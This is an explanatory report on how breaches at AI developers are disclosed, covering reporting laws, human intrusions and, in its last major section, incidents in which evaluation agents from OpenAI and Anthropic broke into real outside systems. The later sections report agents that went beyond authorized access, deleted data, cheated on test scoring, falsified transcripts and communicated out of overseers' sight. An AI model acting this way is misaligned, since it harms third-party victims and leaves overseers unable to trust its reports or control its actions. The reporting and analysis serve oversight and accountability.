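The US rule most likely to make a breach public exists to protect investors. The version that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but can omit technical details that would hamper the company's response. The US attorney general can delay the disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

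The rule covers Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Holding dangerous models doesn't by itself bring a private company under the rule. The rule can also serve the public poorly, because the richer a company is, the larger a theft has to be before it matters to investors. A stolen model that cost $200 million to train could be worth far more to a hostile government but be a small loss to a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. Damage to the company's reputation might still make the theft material to investors.

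Listed companies also describe their cybersecurity management in each annual report, under Item 1C. A survey of 100 large companies' filings found that these sections average about 980 words and that 78% name a chief information security officer, according to *When “We’ll Lock It Up” Stops Working* by Intelligize, which sells compliance research. The sections identify who is in charge of security but don't disclose whether the company has been breached. Intelligize also says that companies have largely stuck to generic language about AI risks.

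Personal-data law is older and covers far more companies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company has 72 hours to tell a data-protection authority about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this to 96 hours. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell them directly. California requires companies to notify affected residents within 30 days, and to tell the attorney general if more than 500 residents are affected. The attorney general posts those notices online, so anyone can look up which companies have reported breaches.

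These laws therefore do more to publicize the loss of a thousand customers' passwords than the loss of a frontier model. Model weights may sometimes count as personal data, though. European data-protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, so copying one could be a personal data breach if the thief can extract names and private facts from it. A developer could reasonably dispute this in a particular case.

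| Rule | What a developer must report | First deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including copying of weights | Five days | AI Office; national authorities where applicable | Summaries of Model Reports, where needed to manage risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the Act |
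| California, SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized yearly report from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Theft of weights that results in death or injury | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymized yearly report from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Theft of weights that results in death or injury | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Summary and redacted audit report every year from 2028; anonymized incident report from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million |
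| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (2025 versions) | No breaches | None | Nobody | A register of auditors, under AB 1405 | None for hiding a breach |
| US securities rule | Incidents that are material to investors | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | The SEC, in a public filing | The filing | Depends on the case |
| EU personal-data law | Breaches that put people at risk | 72 hours | Data-protection authority; affected people if the risk is high | No general notice | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million |
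| California personal-data law | Theft of residents' personal information | 30 days | Affected residents; attorney general if more than 500 | Notices on the attorney general's website | Depends on the case |

### A theft in which nobody is hurt

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a Californian developer discovers that an intruder has used a contractor's stolen password to copy the weights of an unreleased model. The developer has revenue of several billion dollars, isn't listed on a stock exchange, has signed the European Code, and does business in New York and Illinois. The intruder took no customer data, and nobody has been hurt.

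The developer should send the AI Office a first report by Saturday 6 March. The Code's reporting commitment covers "the entire model lifecycle", so it should apply even if the developer objects that the AI Act concerns models on the European market and this one hasn't been released anywhere. An update would be due by 3 April. The final report's due date depends on when the incident is resolved, which is harder to determine because nobody can retrieve every copy of a stolen file. The developer would probably treat the incident as resolved once it had shut the intruder out and repaired the weakness, even though the thief still had the model.

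The developer wouldn't have to report the theft to any authority in California, New York or Illinois. All three states require notice within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights doesn't become one until somebody has died or been injured. California's emergency office could therefore learn about a theft in San Francisco from officials in Brussels, or not learn about it at all.

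The other laws wouldn't help much either. The securities rule doesn't cover an unlisted company. If the developer were listed and decided on Wednesday 10 March that the theft was material, it would have to tell the public by Tuesday 16 March. Personal-data law would apply only if the weights themselves counted as personal data.

Suppose that in September criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The theft only now becomes a critical safety incident. The developer's time limit for reporting starts in New York and Illinois when it has good reason to believe that its model contributed to the death, and in California when it discovers the incident. The developer may never find out, because it can't monitor a copy that runs on somebody else's computers. Even if it finds out immediately, the authorities in those states have lost six months in which they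 could have warned hospitals or helped look for the thief.

The three states might have required a report in March if the model had copied out its own weights. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is injured, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Oddly, a person stealing the same weights doesn't trigger the duty, although the weights may end up with someone more dangerous.

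The public would probably never learn of the March theft through any of these laws, though the developer might publish a vague summary of an updated Model Report. Otherwise, people would have to hear about it from a voluntary announcement, an employee, a journalist or the thief.

### Whether reports to governments leave everyone else in the dark

Critics of government-only reporting can point out that the hospital in that example couldn't prepare for attacks by a model it didn't know was stolen. Customers couldn't ask the developer what had gone wrong, and researchers couldn't include the theft in estimates of how often such thefts happen. Voters couldn't judge whether officials had acted on the report. A government might also prefer to keep quiet if it uses the developer's products or wants to promote its AI industry.

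Supporters reply that regulators can publish summaries. An authority can remove the details that would help an attacker, combine cases from several companies, and warn the public without identifying the company that reported. It can also be more impartial about what to release than a company that has just suffered a theft.

This reply is good in principle, but the current summaries are poor. California, New York and Illinois publish them once a year, so a theft in March might first appear the following January, without the company's name. There are so few frontier developers that readers might guess the company anyway, which gives officials a reason to be vaguer. Thefts like the invented one wouldn't appear in the summaries because of the injury condition. The European Code doesn't require the AI Office to publish any account of the incidents it hears about.

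The American laws also have few provisions for passing on urgent warnings. California's attorney general and emergency office may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The law doesn't mention other developers, who might have the same intruder in their networks, or the reporting company's customers. Officials could probably still issue a general warning, but they'd have to decide for themselves what they could safely say.

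Better summaries wouldn't require much more disclosure. An authority could publish a notice within, say, 30 days of each theft, stating what kind of material the thief took and what people outside the company should do. It could name the developer once the developer had shut the intruder out, or explain why it was still withholding the name. Once a year, it could list the developers covered by the duty and say which had signed a statement that they knew of no unreported theft.

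None of this would help if the developer didn't notice the theft. California and New York require a developer to describe how it identifies incidents but set no minimum standard for its logs or alarms. Starting in 2028, Illinois' auditors will at least check whether a large developer follows its own description.

A law can bind every developer within a government's jurisdiction, which a voluntary forum cannot do, but no government has jurisdiction over all developers. DeepSeek has to report some matters to the Chinese authorities, but the rules that the Future of Life Institute lists cover unlawful or harmful content and misuse by users, not stolen weights.

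## How breaches and leaks at AI developers became public

No developer has promised to announce its breaches, so past incidents are the best guide to what developers disclose by choice. At least seven intrusions and exposures at AI developers or their suppliers became public between early 2023 and autumn 2026. OpenAI announced two that had started at suppliers. Journalists revealed two intrusions into OpenAI itself, and security researchers revealed an open database at DeepSeek. The source code of an Anthropic product spread too quickly for anyone to keep the leak quiet.

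### OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in a story that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). According to the story, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. But the stolen details may still have been valuable, because a training method can be explained in a few paragraphs.

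At an all-hands meeting in April 2023, OpenAI executives told staff that an internal forum had been hacked. They also told the board, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. They didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times reported the breach on 4 July 2024, at least 14 months after the meeting.

Almost everything known about the intrusion comes from two people who spoke anonymously to The New York Times. Reuters' *OpenAI’s internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* and Fortune (2024) repeated the newspaper's account. The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright, as it acknowledged in the story. However, an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in the article did not dispute, in those remarks, that the intrusion had happened.

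According to the two sources, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no threat to national security, since they thought he was a private person and knew of nothing that linked him to another country's government.

The second reason is weak, because a private individual can sell what he steals and the executives could have been wrong about who he was. The FBI was better placed to check, but it hadn't heard about the incident. The stakes did look lower then, though. As late as June 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that a theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing posts about "critical cyber capabilities", so it would be much harder to argue today that the stakes are low.

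Some employees disagreed with the executives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said it was for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated, while OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it. He alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the New York Times published the details.

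OpenAI told its employees about the breach at a company-wide meeting, and some of them were alarmed, but the story didn't become public for more than a year. A breach known only to a security team and a few executives could stay secret for much longer.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz says it listed what was in the database but did not run more intrusive queries.

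Wiz wasn't sure whom to tell, so it wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, Fortune (2025) reported. It's unclear exactly when Wiz sent its warning, but it began looking because DeepSeek's new R1 model had recently attracted a lot of attention. The public therefore probably waited days rather than months to find out.

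DeepSeek exposed the database by accident, but this was also a security breach if a stranger got in before Wiz did. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told CTech that a stranger likely had, because the database was so easy to find. DeepSeek's users learned from Wiz that strangers could have read their chats. Only DeepSeek could have checked whether any had, assuming it kept records of who had connected, and it had not answered requests for comment.

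DeepSeek quickly secured the exposed database, but a company can fix a problem without disclosing it. If the person who found the database had been less interested in publicity, DeepSeek's users might never have heard about the exposure.

### OpenAI's suppliers

In November 2025 OpenAI told its users about a breach at Mixpanel, which it had used to track activity on its website for software developers. An attacker got in by sending fraudulent text messages to Mixpanel's employees and exported a dataset of names, email addresses and basic browser details, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*. OpenAI said the attacker had obtained no passwords, chat content or API keys. It stopped using Mixpanel in its products and began notifying the people affected. It didn't disclose how many people were affected, according to BeyondMachines' *OpenAI reports third party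 data breach affecting API Users*.

Mixpanel said it detected the attack on 8 November, though BeyondMachines dates the unauthorized access to the 9th. OpenAI gave notice before the end of the month, at most 22 days after Mixpanel detected the attack. OpenAI may have known for less time than that, because it relied on Mixpanel to tell it.

OpenAI correctly emphasized that the Mixpanel breach was not a breach of its own systems, but the people affected had signed up with OpenAI, and many had probably never heard of Mixpanel. A developer that promised to disclose every breach of "our systems" could stay silent about a case like this, so such a promise needs to mention suppliers explicitly.

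A second supplier case followed in spring 2026, when OpenAI downloaded a compromised version of Axios, a software component. Hackread reports that the company replaced the certificates that identify its Mac apps as genuine and urged users to update before the old certificates stopped working in May. OpenAI could hardly have done this in secret, because people who kept the old apps might have found they no longer worked.

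### Mercor and Claude Code

Two more incidents followed that spring, within five days of each other. In the first, hackers attacked Mercor, an AI recruiting company valued at $10 billion, and gained access to training data from OpenAI, Anthropic and other major developers. Intelligize explains that the hackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services.

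The developers relied on Mercor, which relied on LiteLLM, where the flaw originated. Training data is partly a research secret because it can reveal which skills a developer is trying to teach its models, and its theft from a supplier is no less harmful than theft from the developer itself. Mercor would have to tell its clients if their contracts required it, and each client would then have to decide whether to tell anyone else. The public could associate the breach mainly with Mercor even though the most valuable material belonged to the developers.

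In the second incident, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool, in a misconfigured software package. Within hours, people had copied the code to thousands of repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, called the leak a national security problem. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thought it marked the end of the industry's "we'll lock it up" approach to security.

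Both reactions seem too strong if they concern Claude Code alone. The code would help competitors see how Anthropic builds a popular product, but it isn't a model and can't be used to run Claude. The episode is still awkward for Anthropic, which must protect far more valuable files from far more determined people.

Anyone could read the exposed code, so no one needed Anthropic to confirm the exposure. The weights that RAND counted as having leaked irreversibly were similar in this respect. Once copies are circulating, an announcement can add only what outsiders can't see, such as how the mistake happened and whether earlier packages contained the same material.

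### Hacktron's entry into OpenAI

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used one of them to reach OpenAI's private software repository. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes Hacktron as a small Indian firm.

The repository is called Monorepo. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that it holds the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient, but probably not the model weights. The researchers could read files in Monorepo and propose changes to them, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carried the Journal's report. To prove it, they proposed adding their firm's name to a documentation file. OpenAI didn't accept the change.

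The accounts could also have given access to other services, because employees can connect these to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, the researchers wrote that what they could theoretically have reached was "huge, including GitHub, Slack and emails".

It is slightly unclear how much the researchers read. Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading source code. OpenAI reviewed its GitHub records and found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata (information about the files) in private repositories. The two accounts are compatible if the researchers saw only fragments while preparing their proposal. OpenAI hasn't published the records, so outsiders have to rely on the two parties, and neither has much reason to exaggerate what the researchers read.

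The news came out in stages:

- 23 July: the researchers found a flaw in Discourse, the outside software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum.
- 25 July: they reached Monorepo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, then stopped and reported what they had done. Discourse fixed its own flaw the same day.
- About 14 hours after the report: OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the problem on its side, according to Hacktron.
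- 1 September: OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.
- 17 September: the Wall Street Journal broke the story, a date given by 张, in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*.
- 18 September: Hacktron published its own account.

The public therefore learned of the entry about 54 days after OpenAI did. No post on OpenAI's security news page in August or September had a title about it. When the Wall Street Journal asked, OpenAI confirmed the two flaws, thanked the researchers, and said it had cancelled the affected logins and reduced what a forum login could do elsewhere.

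There was a decent reason to hold back the technical details. The researchers had exploited image-processing software that many other companies use, and they spent about two months testing the exploit against firms such as Slack, Zoom and Meta, according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. A detailed account in July might have helped criminals attack companies that hadn't yet updated. But OpenAI could have announced that outsiders had reached its internal code without mentioning image files.

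OpenAI's rules also encouraged the researchers to wait. Under its policy on reported flaws, OpenAI asks researchers not to publicize a flaw while it is working on a fix, and then agrees a disclosure timetable with them. The 2024 rules of its reward programme, like its 2023 policy, required researchers to wait for permission to publish, which OpenAI aimed to give within 90 days. The story appeared well within that period. If the same rules still applied, the only agreement about disclosure in this case restricted the researchers, who wanted to go public.

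OpenAI's procedure for reporting misbehaving models, published the day before the story appeared, didn't cover Hacktron's entry, because no OpenAI model had misbehaved.

### Whether it was a test or a breach

The Hacker News describes Hacktron's work as security research, not a real-world attack. The researchers took part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, stopped once they had proved their point, and reported their findings promptly. The case therefore resembles a penetration test, although nobody had commissioned one.

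But under the 2024 rules, researchers could interact only with their own accounts unless OpenAI authorized otherwise, and the Hacktron team took over OpenAI staff accounts. OpenAI seems to have had reservations too, saying that the payment "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". A strict reader could call the takeovers unauthorized access, and therefore a security breach, even though the team meant well.

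OpenAI appears to have learned of the entry when the researchers reported it, which matters more than how the entry is labelled. If a criminal had used the same route and said nothing, OpenAI might not have known there was a breach to disclose. Hacktron said that, across its wider testing, it knew of only one company, Shopify, that had detected the activity, even after the researchers had sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them.

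Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, described the researchers as three ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex. They had used a version of Claude made available to qualified security specialists, but the security company ThreatDown said criminals could buy illicit access to similar accounts for as little as $800. This makes it harder to assume that nobody else found a way in.

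Mint reports that OpenAI moved engineers to defence after this entry and the attack on Hugging Face, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said they "found a number of serious issues" and fixed them. He didn't say how many issues there were, which systems they affected, or whether anyone had exploited them.

### A possible leak between ChatGPT users

The person who reports an incident can't always tell whether it was a breach. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, reported that ChatGPT might have shown him other people's health records and personal information. In *URGENT*, a summary he posted on the website that runs OpenAI's reward programme, Uzonyi (2026) says the company accepted his report as a top-priority flaw, fixed it and paid him $2,000.

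This confirms that Uzonyi found a real flaw, but not that he saw real patients' data. Chatbots make up plausible names and diagnoses, so a medical record in an answer may not belong to a real person. He himself calls this the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem". OpenAI could presumably check by comparing the answers with its stored data. It told him that its analysis was still under way and that it had not approved the material for publication.

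OpenAI may have good reasons to finish the analysis first, since it would be wrong to tell patients about a leak that never happened. But Uzonyi's account is the only one available, and he isn't a neutral judge of how OpenAI handled his report. Until OpenAI publishes its conclusion, the case shouldn't be counted as a confirmed breach.

### The delays compared

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Delay | Who spoke first |
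|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | At least 14 months | Press, from anonymous sources |
| DeepSeek's database | By January 2025 | January 2025 | 29 January 2025 | Probably days | Researchers |
| Mixpanel | 8 or 9 November 2025 | Mixpanel on 8 November; OpenAI's date not established | November 2025 | At most 22 days after Mixpanel noticed | The companies |
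| Compromised Axios component | Spring 2026 | Not established | Spring 2026 | Not established | OpenAI |
| Mercor | Spring 2026 | Not established | Spring 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Claude Code's source | Spring 2026 | Not established | Spring 2026 | Hours | Outsiders who copied the code |
| Hacktron's entry into OpenAI | 23–25 July 2026 | About 25 July 2026 | 17 September 2026 | About 54 days | Press, then the researchers |

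The two longest known delays both followed intrusions into OpenAI itself. The second was about an eighth as long as the first, but this doesn't show that OpenAI had become more open, because Hacktron, the second intruder, had strong reasons to publish. Security firms win clients by showing what they can do, and $6,500 was modest pay for finding a way into OpenAI's algorithmic secrets. The 2023 hacker apparently didn't want publicity.

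In every case where the date is clear, something other than the company's goodwill can explain why the public found out. Wiz and Hacktron wanted credit, insiders at OpenAI were worried, and Claude Code's source had already spread widely. The Mixpanel breach exposed customers' personal data, and OpenAI had a practical reason to warn people because criminals can use names and email addresses to write convincing fake messages.

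OpenAI may well have wanted to do the right thing, and might have disclosed the Mixpanel breach even if it could have hidden it. But the record includes no clear case in which a developer was the first to announce an intrusion into its own research systems when no outsider was about to reveal it.

### Personal data and research secrets

Developers have stronger duties to report lost personal data than stolen research, but in these cases that difference only loosely predicts which incidents they announced.

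| Case | What outsiders took or could reach | Legal or contractual duty to give notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum | Details of AI designs | None apparent |
| DeepSeek's database | Chat histories, secret keys, internal details | Possibly, under personal-data law |
| Mixpanel | Names, email addresses, browser details | Possibly, under personal-data law or contracts |
| Compromised Axios component | Not established | Not established |
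| Mercor | Developers' training data | Not established |
| Claude Code's source | More than 500,000 lines of code | None apparent |
| Hacktron's entry into OpenAI | Employees' accounts, forum users' logins, private code | Possibly for the forum users; none apparent for the code |

OpenAI announced the loss of customers' names and email addresses within weeks but kept quiet about the loss of research details for more than a year. One would expect a company to announce a loss of personal data sooner, but DeepSeek's case doesn't fit that pattern. Its database contained users' conversations, which are often more private than an email address, yet Wiz made the first public announcement. DeepSeek may have told a data-protection authority in confidence, but that would not have informed users.

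Comparing the two OpenAI cases can't show whether the law led to the quicker notice in 2025, because either of two other differences could explain it equally well. Mixpanel was to blame for the 2025 breach, which made it less embarrassing for OpenAI to announce. OpenAI was also much more prominent by then, with more customers who expected to hear from it.

The executives' reasoning in 2023 is better evidence than the number of cases. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They seem to have treated harm to those two groups as the test for disclosure, and the law and ordinary business contracts use roughly the same test. By that test, the theft of a training method harms only the company, so the company doesn't have to disclose it.

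OpenAI may also have gone further than the law required when it directly notified people about the Mixpanel breach. European law requires direct notice when a breach creates a high risk to the people affected, and it's doubtful that losing names and email addresses does. If so, personal-data law may lead to disclosure mostly by making notices routine. Companies have lawyers, templates and mailing lists ready for lost customer data, so a notice is easy to send even when it's optional. They have nothing comparable for stolen research, so someone would have to argue for an announcement, probably against the advice of colleagues.

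Hacktron's intrusion involved both kinds of material. The researchers obtained the logins of users of OpenAI's public forum, only some of whom were employees. OpenAI could have argued that European law didn't require a report, because honest researchers posed little risk to those users, particularly after it had cancelled the logins. That argument would be reasonable, but it means personal-data law won't reliably make such an intrusion public.

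### Events missing from the table

The table includes only events that became public. It can show that a developer has stayed silent for 14 months, but not how often developers stay silent, because that would require knowing how many breaches they detected and never announced.

The incidents missing from this list probably differ from the known ones. Researchers publish because they want recognition, and pranksters and extortionists may want attention too, but a spy who has copied a training method wants to keep the developer from ever finding out. A list like this one is therefore least likely to include the thefts that worry governments most.

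Long delays are also harder to observe than short ones. If a developer discovered an intrusion in November 2025 and kept it secret for 14 months, the public would still not know about it in December 2026. Known cases from more recent periods therefore skew toward quick disclosures, so the shorter delays since 2025 are weak evidence that disclosure has improved.

OpenAI accounts for four of the seven cases, and a fifth case involved training data from OpenAI. This might reflect weaker security, but reporters also follow OpenAI more closely than most of its rivals, former employees talk about it, and researchers get more attention for breaking into it. Google DeepMind doesn't appear in the table, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has broken into it.

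## How developers disclosed break-ins by their own models

Developers have said much more about break-ins by their models than about break-ins at their own companies. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had got into other organizations' systems. Both then published dates, internal mistakes and corrections to their first accounts, in more detail than either has given about any intrusion by people.

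### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face and copied private data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told the public on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents they were.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company didn't know which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face was still checking whether it had lost customer data, but it advised users to replace their access tokens. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, which OpenAI did not do after the 2023 intrusion into its internal forum. The notice was incomplete, but it was available three days after the attack ended, and users could act on it.

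The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not learn until 20 July that its own agents might be responsible. An alert on 19 July had led its staff to investigate unusual activity on its research network, and they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When OpenAI's staff got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

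OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The announcement came one day after discovery, which is fast. But Hugging Face already had the server's name and might soon have worked out whose it was, so we can't tell how quickly OpenAI would have disclosed the breach if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

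The first announcement left a lot out. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives had called for more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. In an update to its original post on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and "a few" more accounts in other evaluations. It also clarified that the "pre-release model" mentioned a week earlier was a research prototype it had never meant to release. At about the same time, Hugging Face published its own, longer account with OpenAI's help.

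The technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. It included an uncomfortable list of earlier signs:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and those on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
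- 5 July: after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI says, more gently, that with hindsight some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered.

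OpenAI did tell one outsider within a day. On 6 July it informed JFrog, which makes the software service, of the flaw that the agents had used, following the well-established routine for reporting software flaws. Meanwhile, the people in charge of the response hadn't heard what OpenAI's own team had seen in May.

Earlier, on 26 May, the agents had also used other people's access tokens, which were exposed on the internet, to set up pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence of a link to the July attack. The public learned of the May activity three months later, and only because a bigger incident led OpenAI to search its records.

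### What the outside investigators added

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on the same day OpenAI published its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

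In July OpenAI said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. After investigating, METR and Redwood concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without being disqualified. OpenAI gave a similar account in August and acknowledges that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis.

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The examples were small and easy to spot, but they mean that a developer can't assume its record of what an agent did is accurate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of the two models that customers could use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

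OpenAI chose the period the investigators would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. It allowed them to publish 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private version had more than 100. The investigators state at the top of the public version that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

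OpenAI also gave the investigators more access than it had to. They had planned a single two-day visit, but after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, the investigators say they worried that their report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

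The agreement left out the questions most relevant to disclosure. Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the quality of OpenAI's investigation as out of scope. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. Readers therefore have a partly independent account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI alone for what its staff knew in May, June and early July.

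According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for more access, saying that investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

### Anthropic's search

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests for similar incidents. On 23 July, two days after the announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems during what was meant to be a simulated exercise.

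*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the three organizations and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, on Monday 27 July. Anthropic published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three victims, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic's disclosure is the best case for voluntary disclosure in the record. Apparently nobody outside the company was about to reveal these incidents. Anthropic found them a day after it started looking, told the victims after a weekend, and made the incidents public three days later. It also named its testing partner, Irregular, so other developers that used the firm could check their own tests.

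Anthropic's first account was incomplete and, in one important respect, described its models too favorably. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. It disclosed this incident on 9 September in a longer assessment, after searching about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious as the four.

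In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with its models' intentions, because the models kept saying they believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It now thought the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that their targets were real.

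The September assessment also described greater harm to the victim of one incident. In July, Anthropic said that a model had taken credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it said that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If Anthropic already knew about the deletion in July, it should have disclosed it then, since the victim's users would care more about the deletion than about the model's state of mind.

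These corrections give some support to the argument that early statements can mislead. But Anthropic chose to handle that risk by publishing early with a warning that the account might change, and then correcting it. If it had waited for the full assessment, the public would have learned of the first three incidents six weeks later than it did.

Anthropic was slower to release the underlying records. On 30 July it promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript within a week. The September assessment presents that transcript as a new release, so Anthropic missed its deadline by more than a month unless an earlier version had already appeared. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained on 2 September that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. He called its answers "insufficient" and said it had not addressed his question about how often an internal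 model had acted outside its authorized environment in the past year.

The terms of Anthropic's outside investigation appear better than those of OpenAI's first one. METR has eight weeks, with the option of more, and can see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a further Claude incident that Anthropic didn't announce. It said Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A developer's promise to disclose incidents could easily miss a case like this, in which the tester holds the logs.

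Meta and Google later admitted incidents involving their own models. It isn't established when either company found out, or whether it disclosed the incidents before the press reported them, so their admissions are weak evidence of how willing developers are to come forward.

### The wiki and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure record over the same summer was weaker when the victim was silent. In May its agents left messages for each other on a German wiki. OpenAI knew about this for weeks but did not disclose it. Outside researchers published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

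The wiki was abandoned and the harm seems to have been slight, so OpenAI may have thought the episode would interest only specialists. But agents had used an outside site to communicate without permission, which is close to what OpenAI's staff had overlooked before the attack on Hugging Face, so by August the company had good reason to see why people might want to know about it.

The Australian case is worse. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal on the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August. It notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by writing to a public mailbox.

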